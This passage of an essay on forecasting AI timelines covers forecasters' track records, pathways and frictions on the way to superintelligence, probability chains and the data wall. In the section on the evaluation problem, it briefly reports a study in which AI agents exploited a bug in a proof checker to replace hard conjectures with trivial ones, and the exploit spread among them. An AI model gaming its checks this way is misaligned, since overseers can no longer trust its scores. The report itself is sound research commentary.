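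It also found that people who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance of happening in the first five years mostly raised their estimates for longer periods by less than they should if each five-year period carried the same, independent chance. At 10 percent per period, for example, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. A similar tendency could partly explain why AI researchers who gave probabilities for fixed periods produced later dates than those who named years, though nobody seems to have tested this.

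### AI forecasts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the short-range questions from a tournament it ran between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These cover subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38.

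Superforecasters and specialists seem to have differed on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI advances that occurred, while specialists gave 24.6 percent. These figures are second-hand, and because they cover only advances that happened, they don't show how often either group wrongly expected one. Still, a forecaster who answered 50 percent to each of those questions would have done better on them than either group.

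The institute's newer expert panel has made similar errors on AI. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and member of the panel, looks back over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026). He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts he checked. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

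| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

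Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical panel member missed by more than he did. The forecasts in the first three rows, which concern capability, were all too low. Those in the last two, which concern adoption, were also too low, but by smaller margins. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Anyone who had predicted every benchmark correctly and inferred an economic upheaval from the scores would have been wrong about the upheaval.

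The largest error in a forecast date was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd says that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result and may take years to do so. If the result holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late on a question much narrower than human-level AI. Survey dates for narrow tasks have been fairly stable, but that does not make them accurate. Todd had given the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

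He explains his early errors in two ways. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two trends. The midpoint was a poor guess whichever trend held, and a distribution with a peak at each trend's forecast would have been more informative. He also projected benchmark scores by adding points when he should have multiplied. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent and keeps doubling, the next values are 8 and 16, but someone who adds two points each time expects 6 and 8.

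Todd graded his own work and chose what to include. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so a finding that others underestimated the pace of progress is convenient for him, though he reports that he underestimated it too. His verdict on company leaders is looser than the rest. He suggests that what they said would take six months took six to 18, and calls this only slightly optimistic, but at the upper end the wait was three times as long as they had said. A planner can absorb that delay on a six-month forecast, but the same ratio on a five-year forecast would mean a delay of ten years.

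*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote it, estimated in August 2026 that actual progress was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take between 27 and 34 months. A single overall grade hides the fact that the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

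Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, relying on its authors' own grade. He also points out that the scenario described the future they considered most likely, and that their most likely date was earlier than their median. When a date distribution has a long late tail, the event will probably come after the single most likely date, so a scenario built around that date should usually run somewhat ahead of reality, even if the distribution is sound. Progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace is therefore compatible with good calibration, but one scenario is not enough to tell whether its authors were well calibrated.

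### From wrong dates to no dates

This record does not justify ignoring dates in planning, although critics of AI timelines sometimes argue that it does. A forecaster who is consistently wrong in one direction is still useful, because planners can adjust for the error. The wind experts corrected themselves within five years. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, although this is again his own assessment.

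Correcting a forecast date can change a plan. The expert panel's figures imply that the ministry with a ten-year lead time should start in 2029 to be ready by 2039. If progress takes only two thirds of the time the panel expects, the 13 years from 2026 to 2039 shrink to less than nine, and the ministry should have started in about 2025. If progress takes about one and a half times as long as the panel expects, the ministry could wait until about 2035. The direction of the error therefore determines whether the ministry should begin at once or wait nearly a decade, but knowing it is only useful to someone who has a date to correct.

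It is hard to know whether the bias will last. The AI forecasts in Todd's comparison all depended on the same acceleration, so their errors, like those of the energy forecasts, are closer to one large miss than to many small ones. A planner who shifts every AI date forward because of them is assuming that the next few years will surprise people in the same direction. The wind experts' revision carries the same risk, since they made it after five years that Berkeley Lab calls a historical anomaly. Tetlock and colleagues worry that the forecasters who do best in calm periods may be the most prone to error when change speeds up, which would fit the superforecasters' poor results on AI. If so, a forecaster's record in one period, good or bad, may not carry over to the next.

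Correcting a panel's forecasts for its past errors on benchmarks also does little to help a planner who cares about a different outcome. The panel expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but was roughly right about the economy. It also forecast when AI will outperform professionals at most non-physical work, an outcome that falls somewhere between the two, and nobody can yet score that forecast. Shifting its date by the size of the FrontierMath error would assume that professional work becomes automatable as fast as mathematics problems become solvable.

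A wide distribution may be enough when no correction is possible. Suppose a preparation costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the change came within ten years. Leaving aside other benefits and the value of waiting, it is worth buying if the chance of arrival by then is above 5 percent. Two forecasters who put that chance at 10 and 40 percent would both favor the purchase, even with medians decades apart. If the preparation cost $30 million, they would disagree, and the planner would have a reason to find out whose estimate was more accurate. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes the general point that a forecast can succeed without being accurate.

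The critics have a good case against narrow ranges and medians given without a range. Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 costs were usually narrower than the models' ranges, even though experts' earlier ranges had missed the actual costs more often. A planner who takes such a range at face value will leave out the futures that most need preparation. The remedy is to widen the range, using past errors as a guide.

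### The missing record of pathway maps

None of these comparisons scored a pathway-and-friction analysis as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* appeared only in June 2026 and gives no probabilities for its pathways, so little in it can be scored yet. The lack of recorded errors doesn't show that this kind of analysis is accurate. Date forecasters look bad partly because people could check their forecasts. Nobody can record an error against someone who says only that progress may come from larger models or new algorithms, unless something slows it down.

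There are a few partial tests of reasoning from causes, including one from energy. Sievert and colleagues reasoned that simple, standardised products get cheaper faster, so they asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then used those ratings to estimate how fast its costs would fall as production grew. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the projected ranges for onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Experts did better here by judging causes than they usually do by guessing prices. But a wide range overlaps easily, and the method worked by turning causes into numbers, which a bare list of pathways does not do.

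Tetlock's nuclear specialists provide another example. One of them wrote in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the places where those forces were weakest. This is pathway-and-friction reasoning, and Tetlock and colleagues think that most of the specialists shared it. But the specialists also gave probabilities, and without them nobody could have shown that their forecasts were better than anyone else's.

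In his 2025 article, Todd also named four drivers of AI progress: training larger models, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. He predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and he says they have so far, but several of his numbers were too low. Cotra's model was similarly right about the importance of computing and wrong about the rate of algorithmic progress. In both cases, the causal claims were more accurate than the numbers. A planner who had only the causal claims would have known what to watch, but would have had no better idea than Todd or Cotra of how soon to be ready.

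To score a map properly, assessors would need its authors to list the pathways and serious frictions in advance. They could then check whether progress came by a listed pathway and whether those frictions slowed it. A map could still pass the first check by listing every pathway, so its authors would also have to state how likely each one is to deliver by a given year. Assessors could then score these probabilities with the Brier score that Tetlock and colleagues used.

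## Listing the pathways and combining their probabilities

To put a probability on a map of pathways, an analyst first lists the causes that could bring the change about and groups those that work through the same mechanism. For AI, for example, better chips and larger data centres form one pathway because both supply more computing power. The analyst lists two causes separately if one could deliver the change while the other failed. The analyst then estimates how likely each pathway is to succeed by a given year and calculates the chance that at least one of them does.

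### The four pathways in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI. A planner who wants to know when AGI will arrive therefore needs a different list, though several of the same causes would appear on it.

The scaling pathway means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and letting them use more computing power when they work on a problem. Performance has often followed approximate power laws, in which each doubling of computing power cuts a model's errors by a similar proportion. The main uncertainty is whether scale will bring smooth gains in ability, sudden new skills or diminishing returns. More computing power does little for a program that searches blindly through every possibility, even in chess, where progress came from searching more efficiently. But if developers could run millions of human-level systems, each far faster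 than a person, the collection might count as ASI even though no single system had become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the central question is whether the world can keep scaling for long enough.

An algorithmic paradigm shift would break with current methods, for example through hardware modelled on neurons or a completely new training procedure. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from the evolution of the current paradigm, which includes work on longer memory and on continual learning, the ability to keep learning new skills after release. They expect that some of this evolution will be necessary even for AGI. Developers would probably search harder for a paradigm shift if existing methods stopped improving. But its timing and effects are almost impossible to predict, because anyone who could describe the breakthrough in detail would have nearly achieved it.

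Groups of AI agents could also reach ASI together. AGI systems might form a fully automated corporation or trade services in a market, and the group might solve problems that no member could solve alone. Copies of one system could exchange information much faster than human colleagues do, so they might need fewer layers of management. But human groups benefit greatly from their members' different specialties, and nobody knows how much a group of near-identical language models would benefit in the same way. The main uncertainty is how group abilities emerge in such complex systems, which researchers understand poorly.

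In recursive improvement, AI helps to produce better AI, which then helps more. Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms. AI systems can improve the code and chips of their successors, they can produce data and tools that later systems learn from, and groups of AI agents can specialise, freeing up resources to reinvest in further specialisation. The process might accelerate explosively or soon stop, and there is no precedent for judging which is more likely.

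The specialisation mechanism in the recursive improvement pathway overlaps with the group pathway. Genewein and colleagues distinguish the two by reinvestment, so a group that organises itself well on a fixed budget belongs to the group pathway, and one that uses its savings to grow belongs to recursive improvement. A forecaster could easily credit the same automated research company to both pathways and count its chance of success twice.

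Only scaling has a historical record to fit, so probabilities for the other three pathways have to come from judgement. Genewein and colleagues hope to find "scaling laws" for recursive improvement that would predict from its early stages where the process will level off. Until someone finds such laws, a combined probability for all four pathways will rest on one uncertain fitted curve and three judgements.

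### Causes and outcomes

People often confuse pathways, which are causes, with scenarios, which are outcomes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes four scenarios for the state of AI in 2030. The table gives the pace of progress each assumes and the resulting time horizon on software tasks at 50 percent success.

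| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doublings at the current rate | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
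| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Each scenario has several possible causes. Progress could stall because making models larger stops improving them, because investors withdraw, or because of government policy. It could continue at its present pace through further scaling or through new algorithms as important as those of the past decade. A single pathway can also lead to different scenarios. Scaling appears in all four, because its returns could vanish, weaken or hold steady, or it could combine with other advances. Knowing that developers are scaling is therefore not enough for a planner to predict how capable AI will become. A planner who expects progress to slow also needs to know the likely cause to decide whether to watch investment or research results.

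Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios and say that the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out. The experts they consulted mostly expected performance in the range of the two middle scenarios, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The four scenarios do not cover every possibility, since progress could stay rapid until 2027 and then stop. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants with uneven abilities, such as "Forgetful AI", which plans and creates well but cannot durably learn anything new. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly sorts five futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

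The numbers in the OECD scenarios are already out of date, because Hobbs and colleagues used information from no later than October 2025. According to Todd, in April 2026 AI reached a three-hour time horizon at the stricter standard of 80 percent success. Horizons at 50 percent success are usually several times longer, so AI has probably already passed the four-hour plateau of the first scenario. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than that scenario describes.

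An analyst can define outcomes so that exactly one of them happens, and their probabilities must then add up to 100 percent. With pathways, several may succeed or none may, so their probabilities can add up to more or less than 100 percent. Adding them gives the chance that at least one succeeds only if no two can succeed together.

### Parallel routes and required steps

Suppose an analyst gives each of four pathways a 20 percent chance of delivering ASI by some year. (The figure is invented.) If the pathways are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 percent. In general, for n independent pathways with probability p each, it is

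1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the four pathways all succeed or all fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20 percent, because the other three add nothing. If no two can succeed together, it is 80 percent. Four estimates of 20 percent are therefore compatible with any total from 20 to 80 percent. A ministry willing to accept a one-in-five risk of being late could relax if the total were 20 percent, but not if it were 59 percent, the result when the pathways are independent.

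Real pathways usually lie between these cases. Suppose there is an even chance that investment in AI holds up. If it does, each of the four pathways has a 40 percent chance of success, independent of the others. If it does not, all four fail. Each pathway still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 44 percent, down from 59 percent if the pathways were fully independent. Shared needs such as money, chips and political permission lower the combined probability in this way.

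Genewein and colleagues also expect developers to pursue paradigm shifts more intensely if scaling reaches a ceiling, so failure on one pathway could raise the odds of success on another and increase the combined probability. Cheaper computing power would also allow larger groups of agents. An analyst who assumes independence for convenience ignores these links, and it is not obvious whether the resulting estimate will be too high or too low.

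Each additional required step, by contrast, lowers the combined probability. If a change needs ten independent steps and each has a 70 percent chance, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 35 percent, so seemingly modest optimism about each step raises the total more than tenfold.

Steps don't have to be independent for an analyst to multiply their probabilities. The rule for any sequence of events is

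P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and so on for longer sequences. What matters is that each number after the first assumes success at all the earlier steps. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable to a technology, in which case each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance, or unfavourable, in which case each has a 45 percent chance. Taken on its own, every step has a 70 percent chance, and multiplying those numbers gives 3 percent. The true probability is about 30 percent, nearly all of it from the favourable world. Each success is evidence that the world is favourable, so the correct number for the second step is 79 percent and for the tenth 95 percent. An analyst who wrote 70 percent every time would be wrong by a factor of ten without having misjudged any step on its own.

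### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a chain of required steps to argue that transformative AGI was less than 1 percent likely by 2043. At the time, Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders worked at OpenAI, though he was not writing on its behalf. They entered the argument in an Open Philanthropy contest and used its demanding definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They included physical work and set the cost at $25 an hour.

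| Required step, given success at the steps before it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry invents and mass-produces cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
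| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low answer. They also said the exercise would be unfair if it failed to condition each step fully on the earlier ones or overlooked parallel routes. They believed they had avoided both mistakes, but critics accused them of making both.

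The clearest example of poor conditioning is the step on war. Much of the 30 percent risk came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But earlier steps in the chain already assume a massive expansion of chip production, and in that world Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might have relied too much on today's distribution of factories. Another critic thought the estimate for depressions had a similar flaw. It put the chance of one at about 10 percent over 20 years, close to the historical rate, although an economy on the verge of automating all work might be much less prone to depressions.

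They had a better answer on some other steps. When a reader objected that cheap computing and large-scale chip production tend to go together, Sanders replied that they had allowed for this, and that their estimate for chip production would have been far below 46 percent if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

Even with these corrections, the total stays low. If nothing could derail progress, so that the last five steps were all certain, the product would rise only to 1.1 percent. The running-cost step lowers the product more than those five steps do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based its probability partly on an estimate that matching the brain takes about a million computer operations each time a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. A critic thought this far too high, because AI already matches people at many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of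 the computing power the estimate implies. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat. Lowering it by a factor of ten to a hundred would raise the step's probability by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even if that probability rose from 16 to 36 percent, the product would be only 0.9 percent.

The objection about alternative routes is more fundamental. The chain sets a fixed requirement for each step, but strength at one step can make up for weakness at another. Very efficient algorithms would need fewer new chips, and highly capable AI could manage with cruder robots. A critic compared the chain to adding up five random numbers, each as likely to be above its average as below it. If they vary symmetrically, their sum exceeds its average half the time. Requiring all five numbers to be above average would put the chance at one in 32, or 3 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders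 replied that their steps were generic enough to cover many kinds of AGI, and that they had averaged over a wide range of possible computing requirements. Their reply addresses some of the trade-off between algorithms and chips, but less clearly the one between intelligence and robots.

Critics also pointed out that a war usually delays a technology without making it impossible. Sanders agreed and explained that the 70 percent was the chance that war would not delay AGI beyond 2043. He and Allyn-Feuer expected AGI, if it came at all, to come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would matter. If AGI were easier than they thought and came early, wars and pandemics would be much less likely to delay it past 2043. AGI invented in 2030 would also have plenty of time to master every kind of work, rather than the few years it would have if invented in 2038.

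They encouraged sceptical readers to substitute their own numbers, but readers who change one number at a time will underestimate how much their disagreement changes the result. A reader who raises the probability of the first step because good algorithms seem likely to come soon should also raise the probabilities of the steps on learning and war. Setting the two steps on learning speed and running costs to 100 percent raises the product to 6 percent, and removing the five derailments as well raises it to 17 percent.

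By the end of the exchange, Sanders and his main critic agreed that they differed most over recursive improvement. The critic expected AI that automates research to shorten the whole schedule drastically. Sanders also expected faster progress, but thought that computing power and money would limit it. He argued that a company of 400 people that automated half its work would have the output of 800, which he considered useful but hardly revolutionary. The chain has no separate step or route for recursive improvement. It can enter only by raising the other numbers, so a reader of the table cannot see how much weight it received.

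The strict definition explains part of the low figure, and Sanders said they would have given higher odds for a looser one. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is about non-physical work, so it would not need the step on robots. Dropping that step raises the product only to about 0.7 percent, whereas the institute's panel put its event at roughly 20 percent by 2039. The comparison is rough, because physical work also makes some of the other steps harder and the institute allows AI to cost five times as much as human labour, but the gap is still wide.

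Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy", because anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. There is little evidence on how often this misleads forecasters. His warning relied on two examples, and businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who pass each stage, apparently with reasonable results. But businesses can usually measure those shares, while there are no past AGIs from which to estimate the probabilities of the ten steps. The table is a useful list of things to investigate, but the 0.4 percent estimate is too sensitive to how the steps depend on one another for a planner to rely on it.

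### Why detailed stories seem likely

Multiplying the probabilities is still worthwhile because, without this step, people tend to find a sequence of events more likely as it gains details, even though each added detail can only make the whole sequence less likely.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of respondents chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics have suggested that some people read the first option as "a bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the answer reasonable.

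That explanation doesn't fit another of their experiments, in which each participant saw only one version. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension of relations would follow. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Similarly, a reader might give a vivid account of how scaling leads to automated research and then to ASI by 2040 a higher probability than they would have given "ASI by 2040" alone.

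Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains how descriptions influence such judgements. People, on this account, judge the strength of evidence for a description of an event, and the same event can have several descriptions. If s(A) is the support that someone finds for description A, and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

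When people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities usually add up to more than the probability they would give the whole event, because dividing it reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. In one experiment, students estimated that 58 percent of deaths were due to natural causes. Students who instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73 percent. Support theory therefore predicts that a panel asked about four pathways to ASI one at a time will give answers that imply a higher total probability than a panel asked about ASI by any route.

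Dividing up the alternative has the opposite effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed five ways for the world to derail AGI, which on this theory would make failure seem more likely than the single phrase "something goes wrong" would. A map that lists both pathways and frictions is more balanced, but the two effects may not cancel out.

Experts also tend to assign too much total probability when they consider scenarios in detail. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes rose until they added up to far more than 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the flexible, eclectic thinkers whose forecasts were otherwise the most accurate, perhaps because they found it easiest to imagine how each future might come about. An analyst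 can partly guard against this error by asking for probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes and making them add up to 100 percent. This check does not work for pathways, because more than one may succeed. For pathways, it helps to ask one group about the whole event and another about each pathway, then investigate any difference.

### Leaving a pathway out

Leaving out a pathway can only lower the calculated probability that the change happens, so an analyst who keeps the list short to guard against seductive stories risks underestimating it. Four independent pathways at 20 percent each give a total of 59 percent, and adding a forgotten fifth at the same probability raises it to 67 percent. An analyst who had listed only scaling would have calculated 20 percent.

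Omissions matter most when the calculated probability is very low. If there were one independent route to transformative AGI outside Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain, with a 5 percent chance of success by 2043, the total would rise more than thirteenfold, from 0.4 to 5.4 percent. Their figure is therefore sound only if their ten estimates are good and it is nearly certain that no such route exists.

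People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 percent of failures to a final category, "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without several of its major branches. Based on the first group's estimates, they should have assigned about 47 percent to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14 percent. Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

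Technology maps become incomplete in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues attribute most of the progress in generative AI between 2012 and 2023 to larger models, more data and more computing power for training. In 2024 and 2025, part of the progress came from training models to reason step by step and letting them compute for longer before answering. A forecaster in 2022 who equated scaling with larger training runs would have left these methods out. The four pathways of Genewein and colleagues also omit whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain in software, which Nick Bostrom listed among the routes to superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). It may be a slow route, but listing it with a low probability would make it easier for readers to criticise that judgement than if it were left out.

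The simplest remedy is to add an entry for unlisted pathways and give it a probability. The fault-tree experiment suggests that an analyst's first guess for it will be too low. Counting how often progress in the same field arrived by a pathway missing from all the old maps might give a better estimate. For AI, where the maps are few and recent, the analyst can at least calculate the total with the extra entry at 5, 10 and 20 percent. With four independent pathways at 20 percent each, raising the extra entry from 5 to 20 percent moves the total only from 61 to 67 percent, so the ministry's decision would rarely depend on the choice. With the 0.4 percent from the chain of ten steps, the same change moves the total from about 5 to about 20 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the unlisted pathways.

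## Telling a delay from a block

The chance that a pathway produces the technology by a given year depends largely on the frictions it meets. A one-year delay in AI progress changes little for a ministry with a ten-year lead time, but a twenty-year halt would let the ministry spend its money on something else. When progress first slows, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a delay or a block.

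### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues pair each of their seven frictions with developments that might counter it.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good data for training larger models | Synthetic data, simulations, AI that learns from its own attempts, methods that need less data |
| Economic and resource limits | Money, chips, energy and data-centre sites cannot grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
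| Insufficient neural paradigm | Large pretrained neural networks, even with later additions, cannot reach AGI | Research that extends or replaces them, perhaps with help from AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort as easy discoveries run out | AI that forms better hypotheses and needs fewer experiments, cheaper digital researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data | More and faster AI working in groups, learning through interaction |
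| Evaluation problem | Developers cannot build tests fast enough to measure and guide general abilities above human level | AI that writes tests and helps human reviewers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead people to limit progress | Economic and political pressure, rivalry between countries |

They call the list non-exhaustive and leave open how large each friction is, though their comments suggest they expect delays more than blocks. They think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. They call harder research "perhaps only a minor friction" and worry more about the evaluation problem.

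An analyst can learn more about a friction by asking which pathways it affects, when it takes effect, how much it slows them and how it could be overcome. The abstraction barrier, for example, mainly affects the scaling pathway. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. If today's models have a similar limitation, it would take effect once they had mastered what people already know. Overcoming it might require testing new concepts against the physical world, in which case progress would continue at the speed of laboratory experiments. Groups of AI systems might also outperform people without any single system crossing the barrier.

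The evaluation problem mainly threatens recursive improvement, which needs a reliable way to tell whether each new system is better than the last. The problem has already appeared on a small scale in a study that Genewein and colleagues describe, where AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. Training a successor on the agents' scores would have rewarded cheating.

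### How size and onset set the date

Suppose a goal needs a millionfold rise in effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, it takes six years. Now suppose a friction cuts growth to twofold a year after year three. Developers have achieved a factor of 1,000 by then and need another factor of 1,000, which takes about ten doublings, so the goal arrives in year 13. In general, if effective compute grows by a factor g each year until year t and by h each year after that, a total rise of G takes

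t + log(G / gᵗ) / log(h) years.

The table applies this to the millionfold goal, with tenfold growth before the friction begins.

| Friction begins | Growth falls to 5x | Growth falls to 3x | Growth falls to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 1 | 8.2 years | 11.5 years | 17.6 years |
| After year 3 | 7.3 years | 9.3 years | 13.0 years |
| After year 5 | 6.4 years | 7.1 years | 8.3 years |

A cut to twofold growth after year five delays the goal about as much as a cut to fivefold growth after year one. If growth stops for good, h is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the formula gives no date. But a two-year stop followed by a full recovery delays the goal only to year eight, five years earlier than with a permanent cut to twofold growth after year three. A temporary blocker can therefore cause a shorter delay than a lasting friction.

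It is harder to say what would cut growth that far. If investment stopped growing after year three, but computing power per dollar kept rising 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year and reach the goal after about 7.6 years.

That calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when computing power grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ends up proportional to the growth rate of the computing power used for experiments. Without growth in investment, physical computing power would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, which on a logarithmic scale is 31 percent of its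 former rate. Growth in algorithmic efficiency would slow in the same proportion, from threefold to 1.4-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow only about 2.1-fold a year, and the goal would take a little over 12 years. The loss of investment growth would therefore delay the goal by more than six years, compared with less than two if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. They projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggested. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years. It was longer because the stricter milestone comes later on any trend, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

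These dates are probably too late. They start from a trend of time horizons doubling every seven months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland now assume 4 to 4.5 months, which would put more milestones before the slowdown. The evidence for the model is also thin. Within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizons rose with training compute at similar rates but levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive.

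### The data wall

Developers measure training text in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compare the stock of public human text with the amount developers use. In their revised estimate, the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that developers can train on only 10 to 40 percent of it without losing much performance, but can get three to five times as much value from that part by training on it repeatedly. These adjustments roughly cancel, leaving about 400 trillion tokens.

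The largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in just under four years. That is close to 2028, the median date Villalobos and colleagues give for using up the stock, within a range of 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for their size, which makes the models cheaper to run.

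Even a large error in the estimated stock of text barely changes the date when it runs out. Doubling the stock would delay that date by less than ten months. Adding social media and private messages would delay it by about a year and a half, but would seriously compromise privacy. Quality standards matter more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10 trillion tokens, and developers are already close to using that much. The difference between 10 trillion and 400 trillion tokens equals about four years of growth in use.

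The first version of the estimate, in 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reports that the researchers later postponed that date, partly because developers had learned to get more from their data and to train on the same sources several times. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to get round the shortage, probably with synthetic data, and do not predict that AI progress will stop when the text runs out. The evidence that synthetic data would work was mixed at the time, and models trained repeatedly on their own output tended to produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text.

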